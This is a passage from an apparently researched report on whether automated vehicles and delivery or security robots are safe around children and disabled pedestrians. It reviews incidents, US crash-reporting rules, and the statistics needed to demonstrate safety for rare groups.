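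In its letter of 27 November, NHTSA asked Cruise for documents on its ability to identify children and people in unusual positions, such as someone who has fallen, and to predict their behaviour. NHTSA's definition of vulnerable road users also included people in wheelchairs. It later closed the case on the basis of a recall that Cruise had filed on 7 November, nearly three weeks before the letter, so the recall can't have been a response to those questions. The Cruise case suggests but does not establish that scarce data made the cars dangerous to children. The company's own staff thought the problem real enough to write down, but the public knows of their documents mainly through the press, and there is no known collision with a child to test their worries against.

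### Two allegations from 2026

On the last Friday of August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street with her father in San Francisco's Noe Valley neighbourhood. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, relays the father's account from the San Francisco Chronicle. A Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes the car could easily have killed her. Waymo says its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

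The company disputes the allegation that the car nearly hit her. The father said that the car appeared to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but that he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. Nothing in either account suggests that the car failed to detect a child. The two sides still disagree about whether the car should have set off while she was in the crosswalk, which is a question of caution, and whether it braked for her or for the stroller. The car's log should show whether it had stopped before the stroller moved.

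The log would also be worth seeing because a toddler on the ground is about the hardest pedestrian for a car to detect, and the official braking tests don't include one. If the car detected her after she fell and stopped for her, that would be a small piece of evidence in Waymo's favour, of a kind that is otherwise missing.

The other allegation, made in a petition that NHTSA received in September 2026, is that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the petitioner supplied links to three videos, about 1,000 vehicles are involved, and no crashes or injuries have been reported. On 9 October, the agency opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition, which is a routine step and doesn't mean that it has found a defect.

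If the videos show what the petitioner says, the fault is a broken traffic rule and too little caution, but mistaking children for adults could also play a part. Some school speed limits, including the one outside the school in Santa Monica, apply only when children are present. To know which limit applies, a car has to recognise that the people on the pavement are children. If it labelled them all "adult", it could choose the wrong limit even though it had detected everyone.

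## Incidents with disabled pedestrians and with robots in public places

Much less public evidence exists on collisions between automated vehicles and disabled pedestrians than on those involving children. In the best-documented case, at the Tokyo Paralympics, the vehicle had a human operator on board.

### The collision in the Paralympic village

At about 2 p.m. on 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, an electric pod that carried people around the athletes' village, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor. BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reports that he was on a pedestrian crossing and had to withdraw from his event because of cuts and bruises. Police expected the injuries to take about two weeks to heal, according to a news report republished by Yole Group.

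Toyota (2021) published its analysis four days later. The pod was turning right when it detected a person at the junction and stopped. The police identified this person as a security guard. The operator decided it was safe to continue and started the pod again, then began to slow it manually. The pod's sensor detected Kitazono walking towards the junction and triggered the automatic brakes. The operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the pod hit Kitazono before it could stop.

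If this account is right, the pod detected Kitazono, who is blind. Toyota's analysis doesn't give the pod's speed or its distance from Kitazono when the automatic brakes came on, however, so the detection may have been late. The police blamed the operator and sent the case to prosecutors in January 2022 on suspicion of negligent driving, which the operator admitted, according to Jiji Press' *Papers Sent on Toyota Worker over Paralympic Village Accident* (2022). They found no fault with the vehicle, whose automation was Level 2, meaning that it assisted a driver who remained responsible. As in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, safety depended on a person supervising the software.

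Kitazono's sight matters to the case for a reason that detection scores don't measure. A sighted pedestrian who notices a pod starting to turn can stop or step back. An operator used to sighted pedestrians may expect that reaction, and a prediction model trained on them may predict it. It is not known whether this operator expected it, but adding more images of blind people to a detector's training data would not correct such an expectation.

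The junction had no traffic lights and only two guides, who could not watch everyone and had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. When the service resumed on 31 August, Toyota had switched acceleration, braking and stopping to manual control, made the warning sound louder and added crew. The number of guides at junctions rose from 6 to more than 20, split into separate groups for vehicles and pedestrians. More manual control seems an odd remedy, since the police later attributed the collision to the operator. The extra guides probably did more to reduce the risk.

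Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, said the accident showed how difficult it was for the vehicle to operate among people with visual impairments and other disabilities (Autoblog, 2021). But disabled pedestrians were common in the Paralympic village, and the organisers knew months ahead that they were coming. The pods had already served the Olympics on the same site, but their good record there gave too little assurance that they would be safe around Paralympic pedestrians. One of Toyota's corrective measures was to retrain guides for tasks that looked the same as at the Olympics but now involved different pedestrians.

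### Wheelchair and scooter users in American crash reports

No collision between a driverless car and a wheelchair user in 2025 or 2026 appears to be well documented. The closest cases are two 2025 collisions between a Waymo and a "scooterist", and neither crash report lists an injury. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10836* (2025), republished from federal data, describes a collision at a junction in Phoenix on a May evening and gives the car's speed as 6 mph (10 km/h). Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10977* (2025) describes one in San Francisco on a June afternoon and gives the car's speed as 18 mph (29 km/h).

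"Scooterist" could mean someone on a seated mobility scooter, but it more often means someone standing on an electric scooter, who can jump off, so it would be a mistake to count these two cases as collisions with disabled people.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the cars are safe around wheelchair users. Wheelchairs account for 0.23% of the labels for people in nuScenes. If wheelchair users made up the same share of pedestrians hit by driverless cars, the chance that 100 such collisions would include none of them is

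(1 − 0.0023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79

or about 79%. Wheelchair users could face twice the risk of other pedestrians and still be missing from most lists of that length. Apart from the anecdotal test with the backwards-rolling wheelchair, there is little else to go on.

### When a stationary robot is the hazard

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh. A Starship delivery robot stood on the kerb ramp at the far side. She later wrote in CityLab that the robot did not move and that she was still in the road when the traffic light changed. She climbed the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up. The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots.

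An adult on foot would have stepped onto the kerb anywhere along the street. A wheelchair user usually needs the ramp, and the ramp is narrow. American accessibility standards have long allowed kerb ramps 91 centimetres wide, and newer guidelines ask for 122. Starship's robot is about 57 centimetres wide, so even if it stands at the very edge it leaves

91 − 57 = 34 centimetres, or 122 − 57 = 65 centimetres

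A powered wheelchair is typically 60 to 70 centimetres wide. It can't fit through the first gap and may not fit through the second.

A rule that makes robots stop near people can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. Suppose a robot stays still whenever someone is within two metres. A person on foot walks round it, and the robot continues. A wheelchair user waiting in the road can't pass until the robot moves, and it won't move while she is there. This can happen even if the robot detects her correctly. The designers have assumed that stopping is always safe, but it is safe only if everyone nearby has another way round.

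An operator can fix this failure fairly simply by marking kerb ramps on the robots' map as no-waiting areas and making the robots hold back until the ramp and the crossing are both clear. If someone arrives while a robot is on the ramp, it should back away. These measures don't require the robot to recognise a wheelchair, so they would work equally well for someone with a walking frame or a pushchair.

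Stopping can also be dangerous on an open pavement. In September 2025 a widely shared video showed a man on a mobility scooter trying to pass a Serve Robotics delivery robot in West Hollywood, California. The robot moved across his path and stopped, and the two collided, apparently without serious injury. A scooter at 6 km/h travels 1.7 metres in the second or so its rider needs to react, so the rider can't brake before hitting a robot that cuts in closer than that and stops. The video doesn't show whether the robot failed to detect him, misjudged his path, or detected him and stopped because of a rule. The last would be a planning failure, because a robot shouldn't treat stopping as the cautious choice when it has just moved in front of someone.

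A group of delivery robots can also block a pavement. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots doing this on 31 August 2026. Coco apologised and said that a deployment error had made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station for the day. The report mentions no injury. The runner seems to have treated the blockage as a joke, captioning the video "Run route was crowded this morning," but a wheelchair user could have had to go back to the last kerb ramp and travel in the road. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk. Coco's explanation of the Chicago incident, though, points to a fault in how it dispatched the fleet, which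 better detection of people would not have prevented.

### The toddler and the security robot

On 7 July 2016 a Knightscope K5 security robot hit a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5 is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs about 136 kilograms and patrols on its own. The boy's parents said it knocked him face down and ran over his right foot without stopping. His foot was swollen and his leg was scraped, but he had no broken bones.

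Knightscope said instead that the boy ran towards the robot, that the robot veered to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into it and fell. It said the robot stopped and its sensors registered no vibration. The company apologised and called the incident a freak accident, and the shopping centre took the robots out of service.

The two accounts imply different failures. If the robot ran over the boy without slowing, it probably had not detected him, perhaps because its sensors covered the area close to its base poorly. If it swerved, it had detected him but either failed to predict that a toddler might reverse direction or passed too close to him. Only the robot's recorded data could show which account is correct, and no independent investigator has published an analysis of that data.

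Knightscope's remark about vibration is less reassuring than it sounds, because a collision that knocks down a toddler may barely shake the robot. A child of that age weighs about 11 kilograms, less than a tenth as much as the robot. The collision could fall below a threshold set to detect bumps against walls or adults. The boy's foot was also at much greater risk than an adult's. A quarter of the robot's weight is about 330 newtons, which exceeds the industrial contact limits for any trapped part of an adult's body.

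### The chess robot and a boy's finger

At a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a robot arm playing against several children broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. Video shows the arm removing a piece from the board and the boy quickly reaching in to make his move. The gripper closed on his finger and held it until several adults pulled him free. He finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

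Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the organisers had hired the robot, that it had played at many earlier events without trouble, and that the boy had moved without giving it time to respond. He also thought the robot's suppliers would have to consider better protection. Sergey Smagin of the Russian Chess Federation said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules.

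Nothing published about the robot suggests that it could detect a hand. If it could not, the incident differs from a perception failure in a car, where a system for detecting people exists but fails. The organisers relied on a seven-year-old to keep his hands off the board while he waited his turn, which is a poor safeguard during an exciting game.

The robot's designers could have limited the gripper's force to little more than the few newtons needed to lift a chess piece, which weighs perhaps 50 grams. They could also have used a light beam across the board to stop the arm whenever anything crossed it. Either measure would protect a child's hand without the robot having to recognize it, so more training data on children would have been irrelevant.

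Most public evidence about humanoid robots near children is short videos, with no published investigation. At a festival in China in February 2025, a humanoid lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and security staff pulled it back. Reports mentioned no injuries. The video doesn't show whether the robot had lost its balance, received a wrong command or failed to detect the crowd. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot designed for children smashed a glass panel, and the fragments cut a visitor. The organisers said that its operator had pressed "forward" instead of "reverse".

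### What American crash reports record

NHTSA collects crash reports from companies under a *standing general order*, first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report within five days any crash in which a "vulnerable road user" is struck, if the vehicle's automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The definition of "vulnerable road user" explicitly includes people in wheelchairs.

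NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields of the reporting form, has three categories for people outside vehicles: pedestrian, cyclist and other. The form has fields for the road surface, the lighting and whether an air bag deployed, but none for a pedestrian's age or disability. One company could enter a wheelchair user as "pedestrian" and another as "other". When NHTSA shortened the form in 2025, it removed fields that it did not consider critical to safety.

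The narrative in the Santa Monica collision report, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), describes the nine-year-old girl as "a pedestrian" who emerged from behind an SUV, so readers can miss that she was a child. The summary also gives the car's speed as 6 mph, so anyone comparing cases by that figure would miss the dispute over how fast the car approached.

NHTSA's database of fatal crashes already records each pedestrian's age and has codes for people who were blind, deaf, in a wheelchair or walking with a cane or crutches. Adding an age band and a box for visible mobility aids to the automated-vehicle form would be a small change. Companies often have video of the person, and police usually record the age of anyone injured.

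Moura argues that nobody can detect unequal performance unless the data show who is disabled, but also warns, reasonably, that disabled people already face excess surveillance and that such data can expose them to discrimination. A form that recorded only a visible aid, such as a wheelchair, would limit that risk but would miss disabilities that can't be seen.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

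The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It applies only to motor vehicles made mainly for public roads and to crashes on roads the public can use. Those conditions would exclude most of the incidents above even if they had all happened in the United States.

| Incident | Reportable under the order? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo hits a girl in Santa Monica | yes | impact with a pedestrian on a public road |
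| Waymo stops 4 metres from a fallen toddler in San Francisco | no | no impact |
| Toyota pod hits a blind athlete | probably not | the village was closed to the public |
| Delivery robot blocks a kerb ramp | no | no impact, and not made mainly for roads |
| Security robot hits a toddler | no | not made mainly for roads |

The order therefore does not require Waymo to submit a report that might help settle the dispute Maxwell described over the fallen toddler.

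In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA responded to comments on its reporting order and kept the order unchanged. It said that requiring companies to report near misses, or cases where the automation avoided an impact, would add to a burden it currently puts at 19,208 hours a year across the industry. The concern is fair, because a driverless fleet brakes for pedestrians constantly and somebody would have to define which events count. But for rare groups, near misses may be almost the only evidence available. NHTSA could require reports only of hard braking close to a child or a wheelchair user, although that would depend on the car identifying them correctly.

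Only companies named in the order have to report. The list includes Refraction.ai, whose delivery robots were designed to run in bike lanes, but not Coco or Serve Robotics. Some cities attach reporting conditions to sidewalk robot permits, but these vary, and the United States has no equivalent national record. Under consumer product law, manufacturers of home robots must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A child's bruise may go unreported because nobody concludes that the robot has a defect.

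### How reportable incidents get lost

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it learns of the crash, which its vehicle's data may not reveal. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9234* (2024) concerns a possible low-speed collision between a Waymo and a pedestrian in Los Angeles. It says that Waymo had received notice of an allegation, which suggests that the car's own data had not prompted the report. Lighter contact is probably harder to detect, because a car that brushes a child or catches the tip of a white cane may record no unusual force.

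Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, cites an NTSB investigation which found that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from social media after two weeks, and of another from investigators after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its vehicles for other purposes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. It also objects that companies are allowed to redact the narrative in their crash reports, which is often the only part that could mention a child or a wheelchair.

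Pedestrians have had trouble reporting incidents. In 2023, 404 Media found that NHTSA's online complaint form for vehicles required a vehicle identification number, a code generally printed inside the door frame. Someone who has jumped out of the way of a driverless car can't read it, and a blind pedestrian may not be able to identify the car. San Francisco officials said that NHTSA was working on a change. In the meantime, the agency suggested using the form for other equipment, which is meant for products such as bike racks and motorcycle helmets.

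Independent incident databases can add information from the press, but they can only include events that somebody reported. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* combines Waymo's report on a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles with local news coverage. Together, they show that another car hit the pedestrian and then ran into the Waymo. In a simple count of serious pedestrian injuries in Waymo's crash reports, the Waymo would appear to have caused this one.

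Such databases can also include claims that later don't hold up, such as the skin-tone disparity in the OECD's record. Omissions are harder to correct. Ackerman's encounter became public because she wrote about it, and the West Hollywood encounter because there was a video. If a wheelchair user finds a robot on the ramp, waits for it to leave and gets home unhurt, the incident probably won't appear in any database, even though the same delay at a busier crossing could have killed her.

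## How much testing it takes to show that a rare group is safe

Crash reports contain little information about disabled pedestrians, so a company might instead count the encounters that went well. Suppose its cars have met 50 wheelchair users and handled every encounter correctly. Even if the cars failed in one of every 20 such encounters on average, they would still have an 8% chance of producing that record.

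### What a clean record shows

Before counting, a tester has to define a failure, for example detecting the person too late to stop. If the vehicle fails in a share *p* of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run makes a high failure rate implausible. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

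(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Fifty encounters without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%. It takes 299 such encounters to show that the rate is at most 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is at most 0.1%.

A test this strict also rejects good vehicles. A vehicle that fails in 0.1% of encounters is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 encounters. A tester could allow one failure and raise the number of encounters to 473, which gives the same protection against bad vehicles and rejects this good vehicle 8% of the time. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because extending a test after each failure gives a bad vehicle extra chances to pass.

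### From wheelchair users to all pedestrians

If one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, a vehicle needs about 299,000 pedestrian encounters to have 299 with wheelchair users. Very few of those 299 may happen in difficult conditions. The table assumes that 20% of the wheelchair encounters happen at night, that something partly hides the person in 10%, and that 25% involve a powered chair, with these three conditions independent of one another.

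| What the tester wants to show is at most 1% | Wheelchair encounters needed | Pedestrian encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with all wheelchair users | 299 | 299,000 |
| Failures at night | 1,495 | 1.5 million |
| Failures at night, partly hidden | 14,950 | 15 million |
| Failures at night, partly hidden, powered chair | 59,800 | 60 million |

Splitting the data also makes it harder for a good vehicle to pass. Testing by day and night, with the wheelchair user hidden and visible, and with manual and powered wheelchairs makes eight combinations. If the tester requires 299 encounters without a failure in each, the vehicle with a 0.1% failure rate passes all eight only 9% of the time.

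A large fleet can collect these encounters quickly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That was 50.7 million more than Waymo had reported three months earlier, or about 560,000 miles a day. At one pedestrian encounter per mile, the fleet would have 299,000 encounters in about half a day and 60 million in three and a half months.

For such a fleet, finding the wheelchair users in the recordings is again the harder task. This time the search can't rely on the detector under test, because the detector's output omits the people it missed. A company that has not yet deployed its cars has neither the encounters nor the recordings.

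The same figures show that a 1% limit is lenient. The fleet would meet about 560 wheelchair users a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean five or six failures a day. Most of these failures would not end in a collision, because most people a car passes are not in its path.

### Frames, repeat encounters and new software

Because a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next, frames of one person are not independent trials. Three wheelchair users, each filmed for 10 seconds at ten frames a second, yield 300 frames, which looks like enough to show a failure rate of at most 1%. But if each person's frames succeed or fail together, the tester has only three trials, and the upper bound is

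1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

or 63%. If frames of the same person are only partly correlated, a standard correction gives the effective number of trials:

total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of frames per person and ρ the correlation between them. With a ρ of 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about six independent trials. Separate encounters can overlap in the same way. A fleet that passes the same ten commuters every morning soon has 299 encounters but has still met only ten people.

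Each trial tests only the software version running at the time, so earlier results may not apply after an update. For example, retraining a network to read school bus signals better may change how it responds to wheelchairs. Earlier encounters with wheelchair users all still count if the new version handles these users exactly as the old one did, but showing that it does requires new evidence. Engineers can retest detection by replaying old recordings through the new version. Replaying them is a weaker test of planning, because the people in the recordings were reacting to what the old version did.

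Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it says, dividing them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it is less informative about the current version, since more than 80% of the miles to June 2026 were driven before April. Waymo says it judges each new release by a separate safety process.

### Deaths and injuries

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to deaths per mile. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

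3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. With 10,000 cars it would take six weeks, according to Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* The target also moves with human driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which would require between 214 and 272 million miles.

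These distances are minimums, because they assume that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

For a group that accounts for 1% of road deaths, every required distance is 100 times longer. To show that it kills members of that group no more often than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive about 27.5 billion miles without such a death, which would take about 135 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026. Estimating the group's death rate to within 20% would take 880 billion miles, more than a quarter of what all Americans drive in a year.

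Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a test would require about 3.9 million injury-free miles for the whole population and 390 million for a group with 1% of the injuries. Waymo had still driven fewer than 390 million miles by June 2026.

Kalra concluded that regulators would need other ways to estimate safety, but that widespread deployment would be the true test. She also warned that overly strict standards might prevent deployment. Her argument is strong for the public as a whole, because a large fleet produces evidence quickly. It is weaker for a rare group, because its members would face the risk for far longer before there was enough evidence to tell whether the cars were safe for them.

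### What Waymo's record shows

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost that far, though not necessarily without a death. It says it doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

Waymo's results for injuries are much more informative. The company compares its number of crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for IIHS that covered about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. They read the crash narratives and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

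| Road user | Waymo: injury crashes to June 2026 | Waymo: expected from human drivers | IIHS: crashes to 2024 | IIHS: Waymo's rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

If 93 is the right benchmark, seven crashes imply a reduction of between 84% and 97%, which is far too large to be chance. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, also found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for all three groups. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found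 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also found that automated vehicles had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers, but there were too few pedestrian crashes to draw a conclusion about them. The interval for pedestrian crashes runs from 97% fewer to 69% more.

The size of Waymo's gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian crashes over the same distance, or 0.34 per million miles, which is four times the human rate in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raises the human figures to allow for injuries not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study used whole urban areas. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, since a car in central San Francisco passes many more people on foot than one in the suburbs. Even at the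 IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes, so Waymo's seven would still be a clear improvement. For cyclists, the IIHS rate gives about 14 crashes against Waymo's nine, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nobody can make this comparison for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

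### What an average gain means for a small group

None of these analyses breaks its results down by the age or disability of the person hit. Waymo (2025) sorts its downloadable comparisons by place, severity and type of crash, and says that human crash data generally lack the detail for a finer breakdown. This reason is weak for children, because police usually record an injured person's age, and the miles driven used to calculate crash rates are the same whoever is hit.

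With such a breakdown, researchers could use the 3/n rule to estimate an upper limit on a fleet's injury rate for each group. If human drivers would have injured *E* members of a group over the same distance, and the fleet has injured none, its rate for that group is probably no more than 3/*E* times the human rate. If the fleet has injured one, the limit is about 4.7/*E* times the human rate.

If a tenth of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have involved children, that is about 9.3 crashes. One of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes was presumably the collision with the girl in Santa Monica. If she was the only child, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 4.7/9.3, or about half the human rate. Waymo may therefore have enough data to show that its cars injure children less often than human drivers do.

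Waymo's record almost certainly doesn't show that its cars are safer than human drivers for wheelchair users. If wheelchair users would have been involved in 1% of the 93 crashes expected with human drivers, the expected number is 0.93. Even if Waymo's cars have never injured a wheelchair user, the upper bound on their injury rate is 3/0.93, or 3.2 times the human rate. So despite an excellent record for pedestrians in general, Waymo's cars could be three times as likely as human drivers to injure wheelchair users.

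There is good reason to expect them to share in the gain, because a driverless car is never drunk or looking at a phone. But that doesn't protect someone the detector misses, and the extra harm would hardly change the average. Doubling wheelchair users' risk from its level with human drivers would add only about one crash to Waymo's total.

Researchers can sometimes compare driverless cars with human drivers without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from all operators with the mix among human drivers. The same method could test whether children make up a larger share of the pedestrians hit by driverless cars than of those hit by human drivers, but it would need the pedestrians' ages. The written narratives are a poor substitute for recorded data. Jang found that in at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed,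 the company's narrative didn't mention it, so a narrative that mentions no wheelchair is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### Learning more from fewer encounters

Crashes and deaths are so rare that safety engineers often count something more frequent, known as a *surrogate measure*. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND report, Peter Bishop (2016) of the safety consultancy Adelard proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would cut the required distance to about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal. This reasoning works for passengers but not for pedestrians, who have neither. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) took a similar approach, using 6.1 million test miles to detect moderate to large differences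 in minor collisions.

Near misses are even more frequent. Using them to predict collisions for a rare group assumes that near misses turn into collisions as often for that group as for everyone else. Many wheelchair users can't jump out of the way, so the same number of near misses could mean more injuries for them. A car may also fail to record a near miss with someone it never detected.

Testers can measure detection distance in every encounter, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car detects wheelchair users at 45 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 8 metres, and needs 10 metres to stop. If the distances follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the car will detect someone too late in about six in a million encounters. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the same average and standard deviation allow late detection in up to 5% of encounters.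 Assuming a normal distribution is risky because the worst cases often have a separate cause, such as a parked van or an unfamiliar type of chair.

Testers can also use Bayesian analysis to combine new data with earlier evidence. They express the earlier evidence as a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. If the prior is equivalent to 200 clean encounters, testers need only 99 new ones to reach 299. But someone has to justify the 200. If they come from tests with adults on foot, testers are assuming that the vehicle handles wheelchair users about as well as adults on foot, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

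The most direct solution is to oversample the rare group by staging encounters on a track or in simulation. A team that stages 299 encounters for each of the eight combinations needs 2,392 runs, or 120 days at 20 runs a day, instead of millions of pedestrian encounters on the road. To estimate the failure rate in traffic, the team then weights each combination's results by how often that combination occurs in traffic. This estimate assumes that the weights are right and that the staged encounters resemble real ones, but 299 runs with the same dummy test only one wheelchair and one way of moving.

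Simulation is a cheap way to test more varied situations, but it can leave out the part of the driving system most likely to fail. *TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to test Autoware Universe, a free, open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the software crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The researchers gave it the true positions of all the objects around it, so they tested only its planning, and the result would have been the same even if its detector missed every wheelchair user.

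### Groups nobody thought to list

All these methods, from splitting the data to staging encounters, start from a list of groups, and that list can leave out people who are already being hit. Teoh and colleagues identified ten crashes involving people on micromobility devices, such as electric scooters. They judged that four might have been reported to the police, a higher proportion than for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. They had to leave micromobility users out of the comparison with human drivers because the police data has no category for them.

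TeraSim is partly a response to this problem. It generates traffic continuously instead of working through prepared scenarios, so it can produce dangerous situations that nobody planned. But it can combine only the kinds of road user its programmers have built. If they haven't modelled a person who pushes a wheelchair backwards, no such person will appear, however long the simulation runs.

Statisticians can estimate how much a list leaves out. The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

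kinds seen exactly once / total observations

If reviewers watch 10,000 randomly chosen pedestrian encounters, sort the people by how they look and move, and find 20 kinds that appear only once, then an estimated 20/10,000, or 0.2%, of encounters involve kinds of people the reviewers never saw. A fleet with 560,000 encounters a day would meet more than 1,000 such people daily.

The estimate depends on reviewers noticing which differences matter. If they classify Treviranus's friend Adam as a "wheelchair user", they won't count him as a new kind.

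## Methods and rules for showing coverage before deployment

A company can ask people who move in unusual ways to take part in tests, rather than wait for someone like Adam to pass one of its cars. It can search its recordings for more examples of such people, generate artificial ones, and look for patterns in its detector's mistakes. It can also design a vehicle whose safety depends less on recognising people.

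### Recording the people who are missing

In targeted recording, a team recruits people from a rare group and films them in planned conditions, such as crossing at night or coming out from behind a van. If 100 wheelchair users each spend two minutes in view and annotators label two frames a second, the team gets

100 × 120 × 2 = 24,000 boxes

which is nearly 50 times the number of wheelchair boxes in nuScenes. These boxes still show only 100 people, so recruiting a wider range of people matters more than filming each for longer. Recruiting regular users also avoids the main weakness of datasets in which students play the part.

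Detailed labels help a team find what its data still lacks. The WCID wheelchair images from Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues come in 192 groups of related pictures, with labels for viewpoint, setting, lighting and whether something hides part of the chair. But there are only 467 images, an average of 29 for each of the 16 combinations of four viewpoints, two kinds of lighting and two kinds of chair. Moura also wants data on places, such as the location of dropped kerbs, which could help predict where a wheelchair user will have to travel in the road.

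The largest measured gains for rare groups come from Ma and colleagues, who added a camera detector, trained partly on extra images, to a lidar detector. The gains were uneven across distances.

| Object | Distance | AP, lidar alone | AP, lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | under 30 m | 1.2 | 37.0 |
| Child | over 30 m | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Stroller | under 30 m | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| Stroller | over 30 m | 1.3 | 40.5 |
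| Personal mobility device | under 30 m | 0.5 | 48.9 |
| Personal mobility device | over 30 m | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores for mobility devices are based on very few examples, and a score of zero may mean that the detector found the devices but labeled them as something else.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

A company with cars on the road can search its recordings instead. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a wheelchair user, and a search tool flags 80% of wheelchair users and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it flags 80 wheelchair users and 999 others, so only 7% of the people it flags are wheelchair users. But at a minute per image, a reviewer needs 18 hours to check the flagged people, compared with almost 1,700 hours to check everyone.

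The 20 wheelchair users the tool missed probably have the least typical chairs, postures or ways of moving, so they are the people the company most needs to find. It can recover some of them with searches that don't depend on appearance, such as looking for solid objects that lidar tracked at walking pace but the detector never labelled, or for moments when the car braked hard without a pedestrian on its object list. Neither search helps a company that has not yet driven among the public.

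### Artificial people

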